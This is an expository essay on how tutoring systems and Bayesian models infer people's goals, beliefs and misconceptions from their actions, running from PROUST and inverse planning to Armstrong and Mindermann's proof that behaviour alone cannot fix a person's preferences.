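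The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis, or the simulated students may have been too easy to teach. The students rarely solved the new problem without tutoring, but almost any sensible explanation may have been enough to make them drop the misconception. The wrong diagnoses were also of the same broad type as the right ones, so a tutor that acted on a wrong one might still have given a suitable lesson. Lee and colleagues used simulated students partly because it would be irresponsible to deliberately misdiagnose real students who were struggling. A trial with real pupils could compare the right diagnosis with no diagnosis, as Nicolson did.

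## Inferring beliefs and goals from actions

A subtraction problem has one right answer, but many different programs can correctly solve the same programming exercise. To correct a faulty program, a tutor has to work out which solution the student was attempting. In the early 1980s, Lewis Johnson and Elliot Soloway, computer scientists at Yale University, built a system called PROUST to do this for beginners' Pascal programs. PROUST had to infer part of what a student was trying to do, as well as what the student had misunderstood.

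### A bug depends on what the programmer meant

Johnson and Soloway (1983), in *PROUST*, start with a short exercise. A program should read in numbers until the user enters 99999, then report their average. One student's program reads the first number into a variable called New. It then repeats three steps until New reaches 99999: it adds New to a running total, adds one to a count of the numbers, and carries out the line

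New := New+1

which increases New by one. A user who enters 10, 20 and 99999 should get 15. The program never reads the 20. It averages 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 99998, and reports 50,004.

The line is fine by itself, since programmers often use lines like it to count things. If the student meant New to be a counter, the line is correct, and the mistake was to use the same variable for the input. But if the student meant to fetch the next number, the line itself is the mistake. Johnson and Soloway thought the student meant to fetch the next number. Adding one to a count gives the next whole number, so the student may have concluded that adding one to New would give the next value of New. PROUST displayed a message explaining that this line would not read in the next value, but a READ statement would.

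Johnson and Soloway concluded that a bug is a property of "the relationship between programs and intentions", not of the program alone. Researchers studying subtraction errors assumed they knew which procedure the child was attempting, but those studying programs also had to infer what the programmer was trying to do.

Comparing a program's output with the correct output would not be enough to identify a bug, because different bugs can have the same effect. Many bugs make a program run forever, for example. Johnson and Soloway (1984) argue in *Intention-Based Diagnosis of Programming Errors* that students' programs vary too much for anyone to reason back from faulty behaviour to the bug. An earlier system, MENO, looked for known bugs in pieces of code without considering the rest of the program, and by their account it "failed miserably".

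Even the number of bugs can depend on what the student intended. *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business* (Johnson, Draper and Soloway, 1983) discusses a program that should average daily rainfall and reject negative numbers. There are two common ways to write it. In a skip-guard plan, the program tests each number and skips the calculation if it is negative. In an embedded filter loop, an inner loop keeps reading input until it gets a number that is not negative.

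The student's program has an inner loop, but it doesn't check what comes out of it. If the user enters 10, −5 and 99999, the program treats 99999 as a day's rain. The diagnosis depends on which plan the student had in mind:

| Assumed plan | Bugs | What a tutor might say |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-guard | WHILE instead of IF, an extra READ, a missing ELSE | You seem to have trouble with conditional statements |
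| Embedded filter loop | A missing check before the calculation | Your program goes wrong if 99999 follows a negative number |

Most programmers would infer that the student intended the embedded filter loop, because that plan implies one bug instead of three. But when Johnson and colleagues removed the READ from the inner loop, each plan implied two bugs, all plausible for a beginner, and the rest of the code did not show which plan the student intended. Interviewing the student might have, but they were collecting programs from a class of about 200 students working at different terminals.

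### How PROUST chose between readings

PROUST began with a description of the exercise and a library of programming plans, standard methods for jobs such as counting or keeping a running total. The library also contained common bugs and the clumsy plans that beginners use. PROUST took one goal at a time, chose a plan for it, predicted what code the plan would produce, and looked for that code in the student's program. When the prediction failed, it looked for a bug or a harmless variation that would explain the difference. It built interpretations as it went because there were too many possible ones to list in advance.

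Johnson and Soloway tested PROUST on an exercise they called the Rainfall Problem, in which Noah needs to know when to launch his ark. The exercise is to write a program that reads each day's rainfall until Noah types 99999, rejects negative numbers, and reports the number of valid days, the number of rainy days, and the average and maximum rainfall.

One faulty program adds one to a variable called Valid on dry days and to a variable called Rainy on wet days. It then divides the total rainfall by Valid to get the average. With six dry days, four wet days and 12 inches of rain, it would report an average of 2 inches instead of 1.2.

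The student may have meant to increase Valid on every day. This program needs one line to do that for dry days and another for wet days, so leaving out the line for wet days would be a slip. Or the student may have meant to count dry and wet days separately and then add the two counts. In that case the addition is missing, and the student has used Valid both for the number of dry days and for the number of all days. Johnson and Soloway considered this double use an extremely severe bug, a sign that the student could not really design a program.

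PROUST ranked bugs by severity and selected the interpretation with the fewest and mildest ones, which here was the slip. The ranking serves as a prior does in Bayes' rule, but severe bugs aren't necessarily rare. In a class where many beginners used one variable for two purposes, the more serious explanation could also be the more probable. PROUST's selection rule resembles Davidson's principle of charity, since it treats students as about as competent as their code allows.

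Johnson and Soloway ran PROUST on 206 students' first attempts that were free of syntax errors. It gave complete reports on 137 of them, or 67 percent. These programs contained 444 bugs, of which PROUST correctly identified 419, or 94 percent. It also reported 32 bugs that did not exist, so about 7 percent of the bugs it reported were false alarms.

PROUST did not fully diagnose the other 69 programs, because Johnson and Soloway had designed it to withhold uncertain diagnoses. If those programs averaged as many bugs as the rest, PROUST found about 63 percent of the class's bugs. The true figure may be lower, since programs that are hard to interpret probably have more bugs. Johnson and Soloway expected to improve on this, but thought PROUST would always fail on programs with very unusual bugs, programs with plans it could not predict, and programs whose ambiguity could be resolved only by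 asking the student. They recommended a human teacher for these cases.

PROUST inferred only the smaller goals within an exercise. It assumed that every student was trying to solve the Rainfall Problem, so if a student had been experimenting to see what the computer would do, it would have reported many bugs.

### Inverse planning

PROUST used rules of thumb to rank its interpretations. Later researchers used probabilities, in a method called inverse planning. It infers a person's beliefs or goals by calculating how likely the observed actions would be under each possibility. Like earlier work on diagnosing subtraction errors, it applies Bayes' rule, but its forward model describes how people choose actions.

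The usual model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. In situation *s*, the probability that a person chooses action *a* is

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

where the sum covers every action *a*′ that the person could take. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value the person can expect from the action in the long run, given their goals and what they believe about the world. The number β (beta) measures how reliably they choose well. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the action that looks best to them.

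With two possible actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on β times the difference in their values. The person takes the better action 73 percent of the time if this product is 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is 2. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer. In the subtraction examples, by contrast, a slip was equally likely to produce any wrong digit.

If goals and beliefs are independent to begin with, the posterior for a belief *b* and a goal *g* after seeing action *a* is

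P(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*, *g*) × P(*b*) × P(*g*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose coffee is to the right, tea is to the left, and a person goes left. Before they moved, they were equally likely to want either drink, and there was a 20 percent chance that they had the two locations swapped in their mind. Whichever drink they wanted, they had an 88 percent chance of going toward where they believed it was.

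| Goal | Belief about the places | Prior | Chance of going left | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Correct | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| Coffee | Swapped | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 0.176 |
| Tea | Correct | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| Tea | Swapped | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

The two rows with a swapped belief add up to 0.2, so the probability of a false belief hasn't changed. Going left suggests a false belief if the person wants coffee and a correct one if they want tea, and these effects cancel when both goals are equally likely. The observer does learn about the goal, since the probability that the person wants tea rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

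If the observer already knows that the person wants coffee, only the first two rows remain, and the probability of a false belief is 0.088 / (0.048 + 0.088), or about 0.65. The same action is now good evidence of a mistake. The observer doesn't have to be certain of the goal. Even with a prior of 0.9 on coffee, the probability of a false belief would still rise to 0.51.

Watching the same choice repeatedly is no substitute for knowing the goal. If the person kept going left without learning anything from the trips, the probability of a false belief would stay at 0.2. The probability that they want tea would approach 0.8 but never exceed it, because someone who wants coffee but has the two locations mixed up behaves just like someone who wants tea and knows where it is.

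A different action can help. Suppose the person arrives at the tea, sees what it is, and turns back towards the coffee. If they now know where both drinks are and still act on their goal 88 percent of the time, the probability that they want coffee rises from 0.27 to 0.73, and the probability that they set out with a false belief rises from 0.2 to 0.48. Turning back shows that the person did not get what they came for, which a subtraction test rarely reveals.

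All these figures assume that people follow their goals 88 percent of the time. If a person known to want coffee went left, the probability that they held a false belief would be 0.96 at a rate of 99 percent, but only 0.27 at 60 percent. The observer in this example knows the correct rate, and the problem is much harder when the observer doesn't know it.

### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

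Inverse reinforcement learning usually means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they understand how the world works. Anna Rafferty, Michelle LaMar and Thomas Griffiths instead assumed that they knew what a student wanted and inferred what the student believed.

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths, in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, describe each task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the rewards, and a transition model *T*, which gives the probability of each result of each action. A student with a misconception plans with the wrong transition model. The value of an action is then

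*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × the expected value of going on from *s*′]

The sum covers every situation *s*′ that the student thinks the action might lead to. The reward is *r*, and γ (gamma) sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A computer can calculate these values for each possible transition model, find how probable the student's actions would be under that model, and apply Bayes' rule.

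The researchers tested the method by asking 25 people to steer a simulated spaceship with buttons whose effects they had to discover. Each button usually moved the ship in one particular direction, but otherwise moved it in a random one. Between periods of trying out the buttons, participants planned six flights, entering a sequence of presses for each to take the ship to a given place. Participants also chose from menus what they thought each button did, so the researchers could compare the inferred beliefs with the stated ones.

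In 73 percent of flight plans, the model's most probable hypothesis matched what the participant had said about the buttons they used. Some of the remaining plans were ambiguous. For instance, if a ship has to go one place up and one place right, a person who presses A and then B may think that A moves it up and B moves it right, or the reverse. In such cases, the model tended to give similar probabilities to the hypotheses that fitted the button presses, which is more useful than a confident guess.

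The fuller account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the model recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did. This comparison helps explain the 73 percent, because some of the errors may come from how little evidence a flight plan provides. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, adds that feedback based on the model helped people learn more efficiently.

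Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to a game in which students play a microbe and buy parts for its cell. They modelled the level that introduces sunlight, where a microbe needs both mitochondria and chloroplasts but wastes resources if it has too many. They used what 127 students bought, and when the students tried the level, to infer how many of each part each student thought best. These estimates predicted ability on a later test, and students who seemed to favour moderate numbers did best.

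The spaceship provides better evidence that the model can recover beliefs. In the microbe game, the researchers could compare the inferred beliefs only with test scores. The model assumed that everyone was trying to survive the level, but a student might buy too many chloroplasts out of carelessness or curiosity, either of which could also go with a low score.

The dissertation treats ambiguity partly as a design problem. A game can be designed so that players' choices reveal what they believe, just as a good subtraction problem distinguishes between bugs. Rafferty developed a way to predict how much information a game would yield before anyone played it. In a game about learning concepts, the predictions correlated with how much information players' actions gave, and the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as a design chosen without the method.

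### Separating misunderstandings in algebra

Algebra is a harder test than a spaceship with a few buttons, because students can write infinitely many equations. Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, treat each equation as a situation and each change to it as an action, such as moving a term or dividing by a coefficient. The assumed goal is to solve the equation in few steps. Six numbers describe a student:

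| What the number describes | Example of the error |
|---|---|
| Forgetting to change the sign of a term when moving it | 2*x* + 3 = 6 becomes 2*x* = 6 + 3 |
| Multiplying by a coefficient instead of dividing | 5*x* = 1 becomes *x* = 5 |
| Multiplying only the first term in brackets | 4(*x* + 3) becomes 4*x* + 3 |
| Combining unlike terms | 2*x* + 3 becomes 5*x* |
| Making arithmetic errors | 6 + 3 becomes 8 |
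| Planning well (β) | Moving terms back and forth without getting closer to a solution |

The first three errors are mal-rules, which the model represents as probabilities because Payne and Squibb found that pupils apply them inconsistently. A student with a sign-error probability of 0.4 changes the sign correctly in six moves out of ten. The model can represent such a student without classifying them as having or lacking the mal-rule, but it doesn't explain why the mal-rule appears on some equations and not others. If the student were switching between repairs, the 0.4 would be only an average across them.

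The separate number for arithmetic helps distinguish misconceptions from slips. A student who turns 3*x* + 6 = 18 into 3*x* = 24 once may have subtracted badly, but one who keeps getting the answers the sign mal-rule predicts is probably following it.

Rafferty and Griffiths first tested the model on simulated students, whose six numbers they knew. The median error was less than 0.1 for five of the numbers and less than 0.25 for the sixth, planning, which has a wider range. They then asked people on Mechanical Turk to solve twenty equations. The model could interpret over 98 percent of their steps, but this is limited evidence for the model, because one that allows arithmetic errors can explain many wrong numbers. However, its interpretations generally agreed with those of human observers on a sample of steps, and the inferred arithmetic errors correlated with scores on a separate arithmetic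 worksheet.

A later experiment showed that a model's estimate of a person's ability can easily reflect their willingness to continue instead. In *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving*, Rafferty and Griffiths randomly assigned 40 adults to one of two versions of an algebra website. One version made them correct each wrong step before continuing, and also rejected valid but inefficient steps. The other let them write any steps and showed them their errors at the end.

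Both groups improved by similar amounts on a multiple-choice test, but people who had to correct every step were more frustrated and gave up on problems more often. The model treated giving up as a bad choice for someone who wants to solve the equation, so it could not distinguish people who no longer wanted to continue from people who did not know how. It therefore inferred that this group was worse at planning. Since the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, the difference was probably due to the website rather than their planning ability.

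For the other five numbers, the model's confidence was about the same whichever version people used. This confidence doesn't measure accuracy, though, and a later trial of lessons chosen by a similar model found no reliable overall advantage over lessons chosen at random.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In these studies of students, the researchers fixed the goal in advance. But people often work out someone's goals and beliefs at the same time. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used short animations of a student looking for lunch to study how people do this.

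An animation shows a student on a campus where three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers judged that he wanted Mexican food most, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. They inferred a desire for something that never appears in the animation, along with a false belief about where it was.

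Baker and colleagues' model reaches the same conclusion by Bayes' rule. Write *D* for the student's desires, *S* for the situation, *V* for what he sees, *B*₀ and *B*₁ for his beliefs before and after seeing it, and *A* for his action. For a single action,

P(*B*₀, *B*₁, *D*, *V*, *S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × P(*B*₁ | *V*, *B*₀) × P(*V* | *S*) × P(*B*₀, *D*, *S*)

From left to right, the four factors describe how he acts on his beliefs and desires, how he updates his beliefs, what he can see from where he is, and the prior probability of his initial beliefs, his desires and the situation. His choices are noisily rational, and each step takes a little effort, so he would not walk around the building unless he thought something better than the Korean truck might be there.

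In their first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw the paths of someone looking for one of three food carts. The participants knew that the walker liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to infer where the carts were, which only the walker could see.

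In one scenario, the walker looks at the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to the north. He left the north spot to look for something better, so it probably didn't have an open Afghan cart. He came back without looking in the east, so he must have known that nothing better was available there. The arrangement that fits is a Burmese cart in the north, a closed Afghan cart in the west, and a Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and so did the model.

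The table shows how closely several models matched people's judgements. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no relationship.

| Model | Desires, first experiment | Beliefs, first experiment | Cart locations, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker always knows what is where | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
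| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row matters most for inferring goals. A model that assumes the student knows where every truck is cannot represent his false belief, and it also infers his desires less accurately. A student who knew the Lebanese truck was behind the building and preferred Korean food would have no reason to go there.

The full model's advantage is less clear for beliefs, since a simple rule based on which way the student moved did about as well. For desires, Baker and colleagues grouped the 73 scenarios into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. The model's 0.91 for desires mainly reflects the large differences between these types, which made up most of the variation in people's judgements. Within a type, its predictions had almost no relationship to the small differences in those judgements.

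These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match those of human observers. They don't measure whether the inferences are correct, because the student in the animation is a triangle and has no beliefs to check them against. The value of β also came from the ratings, so it describes how rational the triangle seems to observers. The spaceship experiment is a better test of accuracy because its participants reported their own beliefs.

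The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios because the behaviour in them did not make sense for a rational agent. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the cases where an observer would have to decide whether someone had planned badly. Baker and colleagues warn that people may assume too much rationality in others when choices are more complicated than walking to lunch. If so, a model that copied human observers would copy this mistake too.

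Later work extends the method to richer tasks, usually by simplifying something else. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), people watched a player collect keys from closed boxes to unlock doors and reach a gem, and inferred which gem the player wanted and what the player believed. The researchers assumed that the player already knew where the keys were, so observers had to infer beliefs but did not have to consider that the player might be wrong about the keys.

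*Where Do You Think You're Going?*, by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, studies people who are wrong about how their own actions work. The paper points out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person acts close to optimally. If someone steers badly because they misunderstand the controls, a system that assumes this could infer that they wanted to go where they ended up. Reddy and colleagues instead try to infer what the person believes the controls do.

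### Finding gaps in knowledge from plans

The SENSEI system tries to find out what a person has misunderstood about a long task, such as cooking a meal, and correct only that. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a novice who puts a raw egg in the microwave. If an assistant just said to use a pot, it would save the egg, but the novice might later microwave a sealed container. Explaining how pressure builds up inside the shell might prevent both accidents.

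SENSEI represents an expert's knowledge in a formal planning language as separate blocks. One block might list each object's type, while another gives the conditions and effects of an action. A misconception is a block in which the person's version differs from the expert's. SENSEI compares the person's plan with the expert's, predicts which blocks differ, and writes out the version the person seems to believe. It then turns the correction into a short tip.

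Hiranaka and colleagues created simulated students by altering an expert's knowledge in three ways. Some students confused two kinds of object, such as sugar and salt, some did not know about a harmful side effect, and some could not perform a certain action and had to work around it. A planning program then generated each student's behaviour from the altered knowledge. The researchers trained SENSEI on students with one such error and tested it on students with up to three.

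The table gives F1 scores for finding and correcting errors. One comparison method simply used all the blocks that had contained errors during training.

| Task | SENSEI | Blocks with errors in training | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making breakfast | 0.709 | 0.324 | 0.126 |
| Cooking in the game Overcooked | 0.726 | 0.462 | 0.076 |
| Controlling a rover | 0.561 | 0.282 | 0 |

SENSEI clearly learned something from the plans. But in Overcooked, a method that ignored the student's behaviour scored 0.462 by knowing only which blocks could be wrong. The researchers had constructed all the errors, so SENSEI's training covered the kinds of mistake in the test. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, had no such training. Real students may have misconceptions that nobody thought to simulate, just as they had misconceptions that were missing from bug libraries.

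The tests with people also used errors the researchers had created. Twenty users played a version of Overcooked in which they had to make and deliver soup. Hiranaka and colleagues withheld two pieces of information from each user, such as how to open a locked door, and checked whether SENSEI could identify what was missing. They therefore knew the right answer, which is rare in studies of real misconceptions. However, someone who has never heard how to open a door does not necessarily believe anything false about it, and may accept a tip more readily than someone with a mistaken belief.

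SENSEI found and corrected 89.5 percent of the gaps, but only 55.5 percent of its corrections were needed. Users reported an average of 1.90 helpful tips per session and 1.64 tips about things they already knew. They still rated the system 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness. The overlap between their plans and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844 on the second attempt. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since every user received the tips and there was no group to compare them with.

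Unnecessary tips do little harm in a cooking game, but the same error rate would be more serious if an assistant acted on its diagnosis without asking.

Hiranaka and colleagues also tried training the system to compare two faulty students with each other instead of comparing a student with an expert. This version did slightly better than the standard one on breakfast and the rover, and slightly worse on Overcooked. The system may therefore not need an expert during training to find where two people's knowledge differs. But deciding which person is mistaken still requires a standard, which the expert provides in SENSEI.

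The researchers acknowledge that this could penalise people who do the task well in a different way. SENSEI also assumes that the person wants what the expert wants and plans rationally to get it. A cook who leaves out the salt because a guest can't eat it might therefore get a tip about which jar contains the salt.

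## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Without SENSEI's assumption that the cook wants what the expert wants, an observer must infer both what the cook wants and how well the cook plans from the same actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They argued that favouring simpler explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve the problem either.

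### Three kinds of ambiguity

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two other ambiguities, one of which concerns the scale of rewards. If two people always pick the drink they find more rewarding, someone who gets a reward of 1 from tea and 2 from coffee makes the same choices as someone who gets 10 and 20. This ambiguity is harmless because a helper would bring both of them coffee.

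Another ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few situations. Suppose a walker can set out from home to a bridge, and at the bridge can either cross to a café or turn back. The walker always goes to the café. Here are two reward functions that explain this:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out from home | 0 | 5 |
| Crossing to the café | 10 | 5 |
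| Turning back at the bridge | 0 | −5 |

Both reward functions give 10 for the whole trip and 0 for setting out and coming home again, so they predict the same behaviour. But suppose a diversion sends everyone who sets out straight back home. The walker then has no reason to leave the house under the first reward function, but should set out again and again to collect the 5 under the second. Watching the walker after the diversion would show which reward function is right.

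The second reward function comes from adding a potential to the first. A potential Φ (phi) gives each situation a number, and the new reward for going from situation *s* to situation *s*′ is

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

In the example, Φ is 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere, and γ, the weight on later rewards, is 1.

More data from the same environment doesn't resolve this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that an expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential of this kind, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why this holds for noisily rational people. Their choices depend only on the differences between the values of the available actions, so raising all of these values equally doesn't change their behaviour.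 Researchers can adopt a convention for picking one reward function from the set, but the data don't support that convention over any other.

Watching the same person in different environments does help. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly finds that observing one fixed pair of strategies in a game may not be enough to recover a player's reward. Like most work in this field, it still assumes that some of the players are close to optimal.

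The third ambiguity appears when the observer allows that the walker might be confused or bad at planning. Setting out again and again after the diversion then no longer shows that the walker enjoys setting out.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, to separate this problem from a shortage of data. A planner *p* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, written *p*(*R*). A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person's policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

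Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives proves this.

This proof, though called trivial, shows that even a complete record of someone's behaviour does not rule out any reward function, so more observation can't help.

Consider again the person who never pays into a pension. Each month they can save or spend, and they always spend. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour but explain nothing. The table applies them to this person and adds a more sensible pair for comparison:

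| Planner | Reward for saving | Reward for spending | What a helper would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: spends whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference what happens |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | Help them spend |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | Stop them spending |
| Procrastinating: puts off anything that takes effort | 1 | 0 | Help them save |

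The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. This applies the principle of charity without limit, since every action counts as correct. The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of the reward and has the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, so the predicted behaviour stays the same.

Every pair has a negative of this kind. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats a reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. Giving −*R* to −*p* then produces *p*(*R*), the original behaviour. Even the sensible pair in the last row therefore has a negative, in which the person dislikes saving and makes plans that defeat their own wishes.

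The same ambiguity affects systems that can influence people. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. The system could infer that they are rational and want the product, or that the advertisement made them buy something they didn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit the person's complete policy, including what the person does after seeing the advertisement.

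### How badly a helper could do

A helper might accept that it can't know the person's reward function and look for a policy that is fairly safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 to show how little this can achieve. Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy. Suppose the helper's policy earns a total of *V* under some reward function, where the best policy would earn *V*_max and the worst *V*_min. If the true reward function is the exact negative, all these totals change sign. The two regrets are then:

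- Under the original reward function: *V*_max − *V*
- Under its negative: *V* − *V*_min

The two regrets add up to *V*_max − *V*_min, the most that any policy could lose. So whatever the helper does, at least one regret must be half that amount or more.

In the pension example, let each reward lie between −1 and 1. A helper that always saves loses 2 if the person values spending at 1 and saving at −1. A helper that tosses a coin each month loses 1 on average, both for this person and for one with the opposite values. No strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. However, this bound on the loss does not show that the worst case is probable. A helper with good reason to think people rarely want the opposite of what they seem to want could do much better.

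### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. It seems reasonable to hope that doing the same here would rule out a planner that seeks the worst outcome in favour of a more sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is 1,000,000 bits long (the numbers here are invented). A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if applying the planner to the reward function produces it. Adding a short instruction to do this, say 100 bits, turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy. The program for the pair must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise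 the policy would have a program shorter than 1,000,000 bits.

The indifferent pair needs only the policy's program and a few lines that ignore the reward and set it to zero. If those lines also take 100 bits, the pair takes 1,000,100 bits, at most 200 more than the simplest possible pair. The greedy pair and its negative are almost as short. The negative of any sensible pair is also about as simple as the pair, because reversing both signs takes very little code.

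These steps depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character 0, which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs.

The last step is to show that the pair people would consider sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones. The paper doesn't prove this, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". It argues that such a pair must contain information that the policy lacks, because people have to choose what to count as a mistake, and they choose differently. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed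 their minds after hearing an argument.

This evidence shows that people have several ways of dividing behaviour into goals and mistakes, but not how much information it takes to specify one. Ten bits are enough to pick one reading out of about a thousand, and the theorem ignores differences that small. The steps have different standing:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
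| Whatever a helper does, it may lose at least half of the most it could lose | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest | Proved for languages with short basic operations |
| The negative of a sensible pair is about as simple as the pair | Proved for the same languages |
| A sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate pairs | Argued informally |

Even if the last claim is wrong, simplicity can't show whether a person wants something or its opposite. If it is right, the problem is worse, because a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs. A common way to express this preference is to halve a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit. A sensible pair that needed 50 more bits than the indifferent one would then start out about a million billion times less probable, and no observation could change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same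 behaviour.

Other measures of simplicity also fail to rule out the degenerate pairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half would still pass. Brown and VanLehn had worried about theories that a researcher could tailor to any data, and an unrestricted planner makes this possible for any behaviour.

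### What psychology can rule out

One objection is that nobody plans like this. People forget things, look only a few steps ahead and give in to temptation, and psychologists have measured many of these limits. An observer who considered only psychologically plausible planners could discard the degenerate pairs.

Psychologists' measurements of bias would help, but they already rely on assumptions about what people want. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. To call this a bias, we have to assume that the digits don't change how much someone wants the goods. That is surely right, but behaviour alone cannot establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions about what a person wants or how rational they are "normative assumptions". They compare the problem to Hume's argument that no description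 of how things are can tell us how they ought to be.

Some researchers hope to explain biases as good uses of limited mental resources in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would add the assumption that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Psychology might contribute more by showing how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob seems very confident, and she calls his bet. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win.

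If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program looked at the cards or at Bob. Similarly, a teacher could watch children work to distinguish two addition bugs that always give the same answers. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" in Alice's program really represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

In practice, we could learn a lot by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds every time she knows she will lose, most people would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way. For example, we assume that someone who knows what will happen usually acts to get what they want.

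### Learning a person's biases from known goals

We might learn how someone plans by watching them pursue goals we already know, and then use this to infer their other goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved around a grid containing rewards and penalties. There were six kinds of planner: one optimal, one that looked only a few steps ahead, one overconfident, one underconfident, and two prone to temptation. Each kind had one version that chose with some randomness and one that did not.

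In the main version, a neural network learned how each simulated person planned from 7,000 grids with known rewards. The researchers then used the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other grids. In a second version, it had no known rewards but started from the assumption that the person was close to optimal. The table shows how much of the available reward a helper would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards:

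| What the network assumed or learned | Average over the twelve planners |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed that the person is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows what the theorem can mean in practice. Without a starting assumption, the network learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. For an optimal planner in new grids, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the version that learned from known rewards. A researcher who judged the methods by their predictions would have chosen this one, even though it was useless for helping anyone.

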